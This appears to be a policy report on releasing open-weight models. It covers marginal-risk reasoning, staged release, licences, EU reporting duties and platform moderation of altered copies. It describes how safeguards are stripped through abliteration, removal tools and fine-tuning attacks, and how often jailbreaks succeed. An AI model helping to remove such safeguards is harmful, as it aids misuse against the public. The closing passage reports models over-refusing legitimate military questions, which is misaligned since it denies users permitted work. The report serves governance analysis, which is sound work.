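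Safeguards that suit a hosted model may also be useless for an open one. Meta says its safeguards must reduce the risk to an acceptable level for the way it plans to deploy the model. If Meta applies that rule strictly, publishing the weights of a model rated high-risk should be hard, because the safeguards would have to withstand tampering and so far few do.

Meta released its older Llama models under weaker rules. Dombrowski and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results. As far as they knew, Meta had not tried removing the models' safeguards for those assessments.

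Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, under the new policy in August 2026. It has 30 billion weights and runs on a good home computer. Meta trained it partly by distillation from Muse Spark, a larger model. According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model does not count as "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta says it assessed all three risks anyway, as a precaution, and rated each as moderate or lower.

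Meta based only the chemical and biological rating on tests of Muse Glimmer itself. It inferred the other two from Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model that had received the same ratings. The trade publication Verdict reported Meta as saying that it had assessed the model for open-weight release "across all relevant categories", which could give the impression that Meta tested Muse Glimmer more widely than it did.

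The inference is reasonable if the ratings for Muse Spark describe the model without its safeguards, as the framework intends. It would be much weaker if the ratings depended on filters or account checks, because a downloaded copy of Muse Glimmer would not include them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* sets out the evidence behind the decision to launch the larger model.

For biology, the card compares Muse Glimmer with other open-weight models on three of the same tests that SecureBio had helped to run on gpt-oss:

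| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |

Gemma 4, an already available model of about the same size, beat Muse Glimmer on all three. This suggests that Muse Glimmer added little biological risk, although the scores don't show how much better each model could become with harmful fine-tuning.

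According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta said in August that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. That release would be a harder test of Meta's policy, because Meta could not rate the model by comparing it with a stronger one of its own that it had already released.

Google's case is harder to judge. Wallace and colleagues cite its 2024 Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 report as examples of estimating harm from how often the released model refuses. Neither the review by Casper and colleagues, which came out shortly before Gemma 4, nor Google's statement to the Financial Times establishes what Google did for the newest generation. This matters because, in Meta's comparison, Gemma 4 had the highest biology scores on all three tests among models of its size.

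### Marginal risk

A worst-case evaluation shows roughly what an altered copy can do, but a developer still has to decide how much that matters. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one may prevent very little harm.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines *marginal risk* as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. The paper found that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several commonly cited kinds of misuse. It also predicted that this assessment would change as models and society's defences developed, and models have become much more capable since then.

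*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a recommended method for assessing the risk that an open release would add. An assessor specifies who might do what harm, then works out how large the risk would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor then gathers evidence of how much risk the release would add and how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. A developer that only reports a benchmark score has done a small part of this assessment.

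An example shows why the method is useful and where it can go wrong. Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 100 on dangerous biology and sets a limit of 50 for altered copies. Its new model scores 2 as released, well under the limit, because it refuses almost everything. After testers alter it, it scores 58, which is over the limit. But a competitor has already published a model that scores 54 when altered, so the new one adds only 4 points.

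The developer can reasonably argue for release because withholding the model would deprive honest users of it, while a malicious user could get nearly the same help from the competitor's model. But the competitor may have made the same argument, and so may the developers before it.

| Release | Score as released | Score once altered | Best altered model already available | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
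| First | 2 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Third (the competitor's) | 2 | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Fourth (the new model) | 2 | 58 | 54 | 4 |

A rule that allowed increases of up to 5 points would have approved all four releases. Together they raised the best available score from 42 to 58, and the third went past the limit of 50 that the developer had thought safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and concludes that companies or regulators need to set a tolerable level of risk before comparing models. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that developers using their method should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach a high or critical level without any one of them being a clear increase.

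Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a baseline that does not rise with every release. Meta's framework includes only catastrophic outcomes that nobody could currently bring about with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Several of its cyberattack scenarios also compare the cost or time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. A competitor's release therefore does not make Meta's next model look safer. Meta does compare each model with similar ones from other companies, but mainly to anticipate the model's risks and put its results in context.

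A fixed limit is less effective if only one company observes it. In the invented example, the fourth developer could withhold its model and users would still have the one that scores 54. Özcan and colleagues make the same complaint about the industry in 2025, when one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. A fixed limit would therefore work best as a common rule.

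The result also depends on which versions of the models a developer compares. Comparing its own altered model with competitors' intact ones would exaggerate the added risk, and comparing its intact model with their altered ones would hide it. Scores also don't reflect how much a model costs to run. Kimi K3 did better than Muse Glimmer on all three biology tests, but Muse Glimmer is in a smaller size class, and a malicious user with a home computer might find it more useful. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores did not capture differences in ease of fine-tuning and reliability either.

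Better defences can reduce the risk even as models improve. Tse and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order and check for dangerous sequences. If all such companies checked reliably, the same biological advice from a model would be less useful to an attacker. A level of ability that was too dangerous to release one year might then be tolerable later.

### What open weights are good for

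An assessment of risk alone would miss the benefits lost by refusing to release a model. Tse and colleagues begin their framework with the benefits of open weights and say that these may outweigh the added risk.

Research is the clearest benefit of releasing weights. Some work on how models reason, and on how to make them safer, requires access to the weights, which a chat window or API doesn't provide. Outside researchers can also check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. Much of the evidence about failed safeguards exists only because people could download the models and attack them. Researchers still can't repeat the original training from the weights alone, since most developers don't release their training data and code.

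Privacy is a more everyday reason to release open models. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. Open models can also work where the internet connection is poor, and people can adapt them to languages or professions that large developers neglect.

Defenders benefit in a similar way. A security team investigating an attack can inspect an open model, adapt it and use it on its own systems, without depending on a few closed providers. Those providers' models may refuse to help, as Hugging Face found after the attack on its servers. It is less certain whether defenders gain more than attackers. Tse and colleagues say this depends on whether defences spread faster than dangerous abilities.

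The last argument for open weights is that they spread power, because universities, small companies and poorer countries can build on systems they could not afford to train. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, Fortune reported. He also presented American open models as a way to compete with Chinese ones. He has a commercial interest in both arguments, though that doesn't make them wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the effect of open-weight releases on competition and market concentration as a key gap in the evidence. Even with open weights, the few companies able to train such models still decide what to publish.

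Nobody has measured the economic benefits well either. Özcan and colleagues describe the evidence on advanced open-weight models as limited, and they infer the benefits from large estimates of the value of open science and open-source software. They do show that people use the models widely. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

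Developers can provide some of the benefits of open weights without a public download. A developer could give vetted researchers full access to the weights, and security teams could try a hosted version first. However, researchers who need the developer's permission are less independent, and a hospital that cannot send its records elsewhere could not use a hosted model on them. Limited access does least to spread power, because the developer still decides who gets access.

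### Choosing how to release

Tse and colleagues turn these considerations into a framework for release decisions, which sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after the developer applies its safeguards. Concordia AI and Z.AI work with or publish open models, so they have reason to look for alternatives to an outright ban, but their framework does include cases in which a developer should not release a model.

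| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Restricts access or releases in stages |
| Red | The model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and assesses the model again |

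A model qualifies for the green zone only if its risk would still be acceptable after someone removed its refusals or fine-tuned it for harm. In the invented example, the new model would fail this condition under the developer's limit of 50, regardless of its score as released.

Open models also need a larger margin of safety than hosted ones, because the developer cannot watch for misuse or close accounts. Tse and colleagues therefore say that an open-weight model should be treated as reaching a given danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also think developers should state the uncertainty when they report the remaining risk, since nobody can be sure how long the safeguards will last.

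How much testing a model needs depends partly on how capable existing models are. The framework calls for the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, when an open model would exceed the best closed ones. Models about as good as the best closed ones would go through standard tests, and those well below could have simpler checks. This saves small developers from expensive tests that are unlikely to find anything. The drawback, as in the invented example, is that "well below" refers to a level that keeps rising. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed where the threshold should be.

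The boundaries between zones still depend on judgement. Under the framework, developers weigh together the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the places where it may run and society's ability to cope, with no separate test for each. This is sensible, because an ability's danger depends on the circumstances. But two developers could apply the framework honestly to the same model and reach different answers, and one keen to release it could usually find a reason to do so.

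Whether to release a model therefore depends largely on who has to prove what. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, and argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The marginal-risk approach instead requires evidence that a release would add to existing dangers. Its supporters could reply that demanding proof of safety would keep useful models closed on the basis of speculation. The case for caution gets stronger as models become more capable, because developers can end a mistaken delay at any time but can't undo a mistaken release. For a small model that adds little to what people can already download, the burden of proving safety would outweigh the benefit.

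Staged release is the main option for the cases in between. The developer opens access step by step and publishes the weights last, if at all. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which raised concerns that it could help attackers as well as defenders. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a hosted service. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and other preparations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is the company's own account. The framework does not report what the partners found or whether they tested altered copies.

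The order of the steps is useful because the early ones are reversible. While Z.AI ran the model itself, it could have corrected a fault or called off the final step. Security teams could also have used the time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the model. Tse and colleagues say more generally that staged release lets developers and defenders watch how people adopt a model at each stage. Their sources include *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

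But people who use a hosted model encounter it with its safeguards in place. Months of use without incident could show that the intact model is popular and mostly harmless, but not what an altered copy would do. To learn that during the early stages of a release, a developer would have to let some testers fine-tune the model or work directly with its weights. Tse and colleagues call for audits with full access, and for worst-case tests as a necessary step before an open release.

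A developer can also limit the release by offering the model only as a hosted service or by letting only approved users download it. Downloads give researchers more freedom, but every approved user has a complete copy, and one leak would make the model public. Approved downloads are reasonable when the developer has few enough users to check carefully, but a much weaker option when thousands want access.

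Tests before release can also miss problems. If a developer discovers only after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone, it can no longer suspend the release. Tse and colleagues say the response then has to come from the wider ecosystem, including the platforms that distribute the model and the companies that run it.

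## What the developer can still do once the weights are public

A developer that learns of altered copies of its model can take down the official files, publish a safer version, warn users, or complain of a licence breach. For some models, it may also have to report to the European Commission. These steps mostly affect people who still get the model from the developer or want to follow its advice. Someone who already has a copy without the safeguards and intends to misuse it can ignore nearly all of them.

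### Withdrawing or replacing the model

Removing the official download is the quickest step, but it only slows down new users. Existing copies stay available, as do derivatives, the altered versions of a released model that people often republish under another name. When Gemma 4 came out in April 2026, Google counted more than 100,000 variants of its earlier Gemma models, and taking down its own files would not have removed any of them.

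Withdrawing a model also deprives honest users of the one source they can trust for unaltered files, and they may turn to somebody else's upload. A developer can reduce this problem by leaving the model's page online with its licence, a warning, and checksums, the short codes that let users verify a copy they already have.

A safer successor helps only the people who switch to it, and there is little evidence on how quickly they do. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, which still included models from Meta's OPT family, dating from 2022. Downloads don't show what people use a model for, and some may come from automated systems, but an old model can evidently stay in circulation for years after better ones appear.

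A successor can increase the risk if it is more capable than the old model and its refusals are just as easy to remove. It reduces the risk only if the developer has also limited what an altered copy can do, for example by filtering the training data.

### Warnings and revised documentation

Developers can publish warnings in a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had one. About a quarter had no fields devoted to safety. When cards did include safety information, it was often general, such as a statement that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't explain how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards fail. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

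After an incident, the developer's warning needs to tell a company running the model in a customer-service system which versions the problem affects, what testers found, and how to check its own copy. Naming the altered copies would help the company avoid them, but it would also help people who want a model without safeguards find one. A developer may therefore prefer to give the names only to hosting platforms and known business users.

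The warning reaches people who read the official card. Whoever uploads a derivative writes its card, and may leave the warning out.

### What the licences allow

A licence can give the developer grounds to complain to a hosting platform, or to sue, when somebody publishes or uses an altered copy in breach of the licence. Its value depends partly on its terms, which differ between Meta and Google.

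Meta writes its own licences for its Llama models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) groups the Llama 3.3 licence, which covers the model that the Financial Times altered, with those that restrict use, redistribution and commercial deployment. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), anyone who passes on a Llama 4 model or a derivative must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama", and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta.

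Google also used its own terms until this year, and these *Gemma Terms of Use* still cover the models before Gemma 4, including the Gemma 3 copy that answered the newspaper's questions. Google can end the agreement with anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives. Google also reserves the right to restrict prohibited use "remotely or otherwise". That could work against a company offering Gemma as an online service, but Google has no connection to a copy running on somebody's laptop.

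Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation that Google released under Apache 2.0. In its announcement, Google presented this as a benefit for developers, who no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

| | Llama 4 | Gemma before Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | Google's own | Apache 2.0 |
| Limits on use | Acceptable use policy built into the licence | Prohibited use policy built into the terms | None in the licence |
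| Duties when publishing an altered copy | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama", start the new name with "Llama" | Include the terms, pass on the limits on use, mark changed files | Include the licence, mark changed files |

Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence does not grant the right to use Google's trademarks, so Google could object if a copy with its safeguards removed misleadingly carried Google's branding. Google could not object under the licence merely because someone had removed the model's refusals or used it for harm, although criminal law would still apply. Google has more control over people who use Gemma 4 through its own servers. According to a reply to Dawid_M in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, these users must follow Google's service terms and prohibited use policy, unlike people who download the weights.

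Limits on use are hard to enforce, so Google gave up less than it might seem. Chae and colleagues describe several obstacles. Software licences rest on copyright, which protects human authorship, and no court has settled whether it covers a model's weights. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only someone who has agreed to it. Google's older terms treat using Gemma as agreement, but American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a person had no clear chance to see. Somebody who got a stripped copy from a stranger, with no licence attached, would have a good defence. The developer also has to find out who is using the model and for what.

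Some developers also undercut their own rules. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 on the list, but releases them under permissive licences and doesn't mention the policy in the model cards. Chae and colleagues argue for new licences written for open-weight models, which might resolve the conflict between terms but would not help a developer identify an anonymous user.

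In the best-known case, Meta's open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited. Özcan and colleagues cite these claims as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. But a foreign military is an extreme case, and a licence is more likely to influence a company with a reputation to protect, a legal department and assets that a court could reach.

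### Whether restrictions survive in altered copies

Even willing users can follow only the restrictions they know about. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often use restrictions remain visible as people modify and republish models.

Researchers collected information on all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between a model and one derived from it. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps. A step could be fine-tuning, merging with another model, or compressing the weights so that the model runs on a smaller computer. They used a program to find restrictions in the licence texts. In a test on 200 texts that they had labelled separately, 96% of the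 restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those present.

The visible restrictions disappeared quickly, with a half-life of 1.31 steps. If every original shows its restriction, the share of descendants that still show it after *h* steps is roughly

$$R(h) = 2^{-h/1.31}$$

At that rate, only about a fifth of models three steps from the original would still show the restriction.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the public record was sufficient to establish what restrictions, if any, applied to each model. It was sufficient for 38% of the models one step from an original. That share rose above half at times over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth step and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share drops below 20% there.

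The problem starts closer to the original model than its name suggests. In the study, the record was already inadequate for 62% of direct descendants, and models are most numerous within the first few steps of the original. A copy of Llama with its safeguards removed can be a single step from Meta's release.

Openness alone does not seem to be the cause. The researchers made a similar comparison with PyPI, the main public library of Python software, starting from packages with a strict open-source licence. On a scale where that licence scores 1, the average fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Software packages list the other packages they depend on in a form computers can read. A model's weights carry no such list, so each person who alters a model has to state its licence again. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, though the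 size of the difference is uncertain because the two comparisons used different measures.

Xu and colleagues then simulated possible platform rules. Under one rule, a model without a stated licence would inherit the strictest one among its ancestors. This left the seven-step horizon unchanged until the platform applied it to more than half of the models with missing information, because many had no ancestor with a clear licence. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. When the platform applied this rule to three-quarters of those models, the horizon rose to about 20 steps on average, though the results varied widely.

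These findings concern only the terms people can see, and a restriction may still be legally binding after it has been removed from the page. The study also covers only one platform at one time. A developer should check whether an altered copy still displays the original terms before relying on them in a complaint. Removing them may itself breach the licence, as it would with Gemma 3.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

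The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe, including those based elsewhere. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, broadly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, even if the model is open-source. Providers of other open-source models have fewer duties and no equivalent requirement to report incidents.

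A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how a provider can comply. According to a summary by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the severity of the incident. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It also has to monitor outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and give users a way to report problems. This part of the Code matters most for open weights, because the developer may first hear of an incident from the press.

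Discovering a copy with its safeguards removed would not necessarily count as a serious incident. The report has to describe the harm, the people affected and the model's part in the events, which suggests that harm must already have occurred. It is also unclear when a developer could call an incident resolved if the copy that caused it is still circulating. A developer in doubt has some reason to report anyway. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law-firm network act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

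Many popular open models may fall outside the duty. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The FAQ gives 10<sup>23</sup> as typical for a model with one billion weights trained on a large dataset. For the same amount of text, the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a model would reach the threshold at about 100 billion weights. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, and the largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion. Both probably fall short unless their developers used much more text than that. However, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

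The Commission can enforce these rules, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.3, have until August 2027 to comply. Meta chose not to sign the Code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but it would still have to show in another way that it meets any duties it has under the Act.

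The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement tools. A recall of an open-weight model could reach only the developer's official files. The Code states that developers struggle to monitor open models after release. Özcan and colleagues say the Code therefore emphasises safeguards before release and clear information for users.

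### When someone who alters a model becomes responsible for it

European law could in principle treat someone who removes a model's safeguards as the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

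Removing refusals comes nowhere near that. Even the long fine-tuning attack in the *Deep Ignorance* study used only 305 million tokens, on a model trained on 550 billion. Assuming that each token took about the same amount of computing in both cases, the attack's share of the original training was

$$\frac{305 \text{ million}}{550 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.06\%$$

That is about 600 times too little, and abliteration needs far less computing than such an attack.

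If the person can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the Commission instead uses a fixed figure, which is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others. Running Heretic for ten minutes on a machine that performs 100 trillion operations a second would take 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, about one 550,000th of the lower figure.

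Removing a model's safeguards could still arguably meet the underlying test, since it may greatly increase the risk without much computing. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative" and allow for changes to the Commission's approach. They are also not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's FAQ says that people who modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it describes as passing the one-third mark. Someone who removes a model's safeguards today can therefore reasonably expect not to be treated as its provider.

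Under the Commission's threshold, people who heavily modify systemic-risk models are responsible for their changes. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how those changes would affect the risk. But a developer can easily foresee that people will remove refusals, which Google has called a known challenge. By the same reasoning, the developer of a systemic-risk model should account for copies with refusals removed in its risk assessment before release.

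Treating someone who modifies a model as its provider might achieve little. Their documentation and copyright duties would cover only the modification, and the EU AI Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who uploads one for fun. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for harmful modifications.

### The first days after discovery

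Tse and colleagues cite proposals for developers to prepare emergency plans before releasing a model. The plan should start with finding out what an altered copy can do, because the other steps depend on how serious the problem is. If the developer ran a worst-case evaluation before release, it can run the same tests on the altered copy and compare the results.

Suppose the developer had set a limit of 50 on the invented scale from the discussion of marginal risk, and its own altered copy scored 46 before release. If the circulating copy scores 45, the developer had already considered a model this dangerous and decided to publish, and its reasons may still hold. A score of 57 would mean that somebody had found a better way to alter the model than the testers did, and that the release had crossed the developer's own limit. A developer that tested only the intact model has no earlier score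 to compare with, and will spend the first days on tests it should have run before release.

The developer should start notifying others before it has the full results. If the model has systemic risk and someone has already suffered serious harm, the first report to the European Commission may be due within two days. If the technique also works on other developers' models, they may need to know too. The developer can share the method and test scores privately without publishing the dangerous answers.

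Once the developer has identified copies with the safeguards removed, it can ask the platforms hosting them to take them down. A platform can act faster if the request lists the exact files, the licence term that was broken and what the copy did in testing. Gemma 4's licence places no limits on use, so for a derivative of that model Google would have to rely mainly on the test results and the platform's own rules.

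The developer should then tell the businesses that run its model about the stripped copy. It does not change the files on their machines, so most need only confirm that they have the official version and that their own fine-tuning has not weakened its refusals. Businesses that let the public use the model may want to add a guard model. The developer should withdraw the official files at this stage only if the intact model is part of the problem, or if people still make most stripped copies from those files.

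Finally, the developer can use the finding in its next release decision. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its training data, training methods, design, use of tools or form of release changes materially. An unexpectedly capable altered copy is also a good reason to retest. The developer can add the new technique to its worst-case tests and run them on the next model while its weights are still private. If that model also scores above 50, the developer can filter its training data more strictly or offer it only as a hosted service.

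## Finding and restricting altered copies on hosting platforms

A developer that finds an altered copy of its model usually has to ask a hosting platform to act. The largest platform, Hugging Face, offers more than three million public models, according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*. There is little time to act before a copy spreads. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that altered versions of popular models appear online less than three days after the original's release. Over the summer, the group found supposed copies of one Alibaba model within a day of its release.

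### How many altered copies there are

Counts of altered models from 2026 range from 3,500 to 29,000, mostly because they cover different things. Weidmann's count, the lowest, includes only models that people made with his own removal tool. Stokel-Walker's article for the AI publication Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), gives a figure for three labels that uploaders use on Hugging Face.

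| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Over 3,500 | Models made with one removal tool | Weidmann |
| May | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
| July | Over 6,500 | Models on Hugging Face labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of a removal tool | Stokel-Walker |
| Late September | Over 29,000 | Repositories on Hugging Face that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards | Tech Against Terrorism |

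The NPR report on WXXI News gives the best evidence of growth because it compares the same category at two dates. Hugging Face had about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. The July count of 6,500 covered two more labels than the May count but was only about 500 higher, so either many models carry more than one label or the two searches worked differently. The jump to 29,000 in September probably owes more to a broader search than to growth. A repository is also a folder of files, so one altered model can fill several if people compress it to different sizes or upload it again.

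Counts based on labels depend on what uploaders choose to write. They may call a model uncensored to attract attention even if it still refuses many requests, and they can leave the word out to avoid notice. If the count is accurate, 29,000 repositories would be about 1% of what Hugging Face hosts.

Weidmann also claimed 13 million downloads for the models made with his tool, an average of roughly 3,700 per model. As with Gemma's billion downloads, that isn't a count of users, and it can leave out people who use a model through another service. LBC reports that a self-described Nazi republished one altered model as a paid chatbot for $14.88, and his customers could use it without downloading anything from Hugging Face.

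### Hugging Face's rules and one removal

Hugging Face bans content meant to gain unauthorised access to systems or generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from a service that tracks changes in platforms' terms. Hugging Face can act immediately on clear violations. It can take content down or close accounts, and users can complain about a decision. It can also restrict a model that doesn't clearly break any listed rule if it sees a new kind of risk, but ConductAtlas notes that this clause includes no criteria or guarantee of notice.

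If content could generate child sexual exploitation material or support for terrorism, the policy also requires the uploader to take steps to reduce that risk before uploading it. Read literally, this could cover many abliterated models, because their makers have removed the training that would have made them refuse requests for such material. Hugging Face evidently doesn't read it that way, since it hosts thousands of them.

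Jernite told CBS News that the company "conducts ongoing moderation" and regularly acts on models that break its policy. He said "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". He welcomed Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark as one signal among many, but said some of the group's recommendations were incompatible with open research and might make the wider ecosystem less safe.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), which summarizes an investigation by Transformer, reports that other models by the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader claimed that a version had successfully produced ransomware and programs that record keystrokes in tests.

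It's hard to find a consistent rule in this. The removed model's advertising was unusually blunt, but a claim of success at writing ransomware is blunt too, and the policy forbids content that generates malicious code. Hugging Face may act only on what people report to it. Models that plainly violate its content policy have stayed up before. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the platform designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

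Removing one version of GLM-5.3 probably did little to limit access to the model's abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the original for Anthropic and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. An attacker could therefore download the original instead of an altered copy. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in the comparison, though its researchers also acknowledge that the model's abilities can help defenders.

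Stokel-Walker thinks Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face makes the question of enforcement more pressing. The companies announced the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials at the US Justice Department have asked whether owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels through which AI models reach their users.

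Jensen Huang, who had championed open models as Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that his company would keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* Hugging Face's head of product, Jeff Boudier, told Clubic that the sale changes nothing for users. The security publication Hive Security found no evidence linking the October removal to Nvidia, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late*.

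### Options other than removal

A platform can also restrict a model without deleting it. It can require users to log in, accept conditions or prove who they are before they download the files. It can label the model or keep it out of search results. These measures affect different people, so a platform may want to combine them.

Requiring users only to accept conditions before they download a model will stop few people who intend harm. Verifying identity is a stronger deterrent, because a user's name is on record if they later commit a crime. Security researchers can still get the model, though they give up some privacy. However, a single approved user can upload the files elsewhere.

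Labels mainly help people who don't want an altered model. A company choosing a customer-service model should be able to see whether someone has removed the model's refusals and which model it came from. But labels also help people who want altered models find them, and many uploaders already advertise their models as "uncensored". A mandatory label therefore makes more sense if the platform also leaves the model out of its search results and recommendations. Researchers could still reach the page by a direct link, but so could anyone who finds that link on a forum, so limits on search mostly affect casual users.

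Tech Against Terrorism asks for search limits and identity checks on copies that fail a test. CBS News summarises the proposal more strictly, as a ban on public repositories hosting models with their safeguards removed. The National also quotes the group as wanting platforms to work with open-source developers.

Testing every altered copy may be affordable. Hadley put the benchmark's cost at $500. If that covered all 162 models, testing 29,000 repositories at the same rate would cost about $90,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a platform would have to run each altered copy itself, and some are very large.

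GitHub already restricts code that attackers are using in active campaigns. It usually puts the code behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. Where it can, it contacts the project's owners and makes the restriction temporary, and owners can appeal. For AI tools that could produce prohibited content, GitHub considers the project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links to other sites, as well as the help its maintainers give users.

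A platform that judged models by their context could distinguish one sold for attacks from one published for research. But an uploader can rewrite the description without changing the weights, so a platform that relied on marketing alone would still host the same models, with more discreet descriptions.

### Whether to ban altered models as a class

The case for banning altered models is that they are dangerous by design and free to anyone. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, argues that the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, also worries about the models' tone. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to talk of building a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which could draw an isolated person further in.

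Altered models can also harm the people who download them. A security researcher who scanned more than three million repositories found malicious software in five "uncensored" models, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese news item. One uploader published a model on 14 November 2026 that contained malicious code but no means of running it. An update on 26 November activated the code, which stole saved passwords from web browsers. A platform therefore has to scan files again whenever they change. It can remove such models under its existing rules without deciding whether to allow models whose refusals have been removed.

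Opponents of a ban point to legitimate work that ordinary models refuse to do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees clear risks in giving altered models away but considers them effective tools for professionals who investigate vulnerabilities. Hunter said that police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote legitimate military questions to test 31 public models and three military ones. The highest refusal rate was 98.2%, an extreme case that would make the model nearly useless to a soldier.

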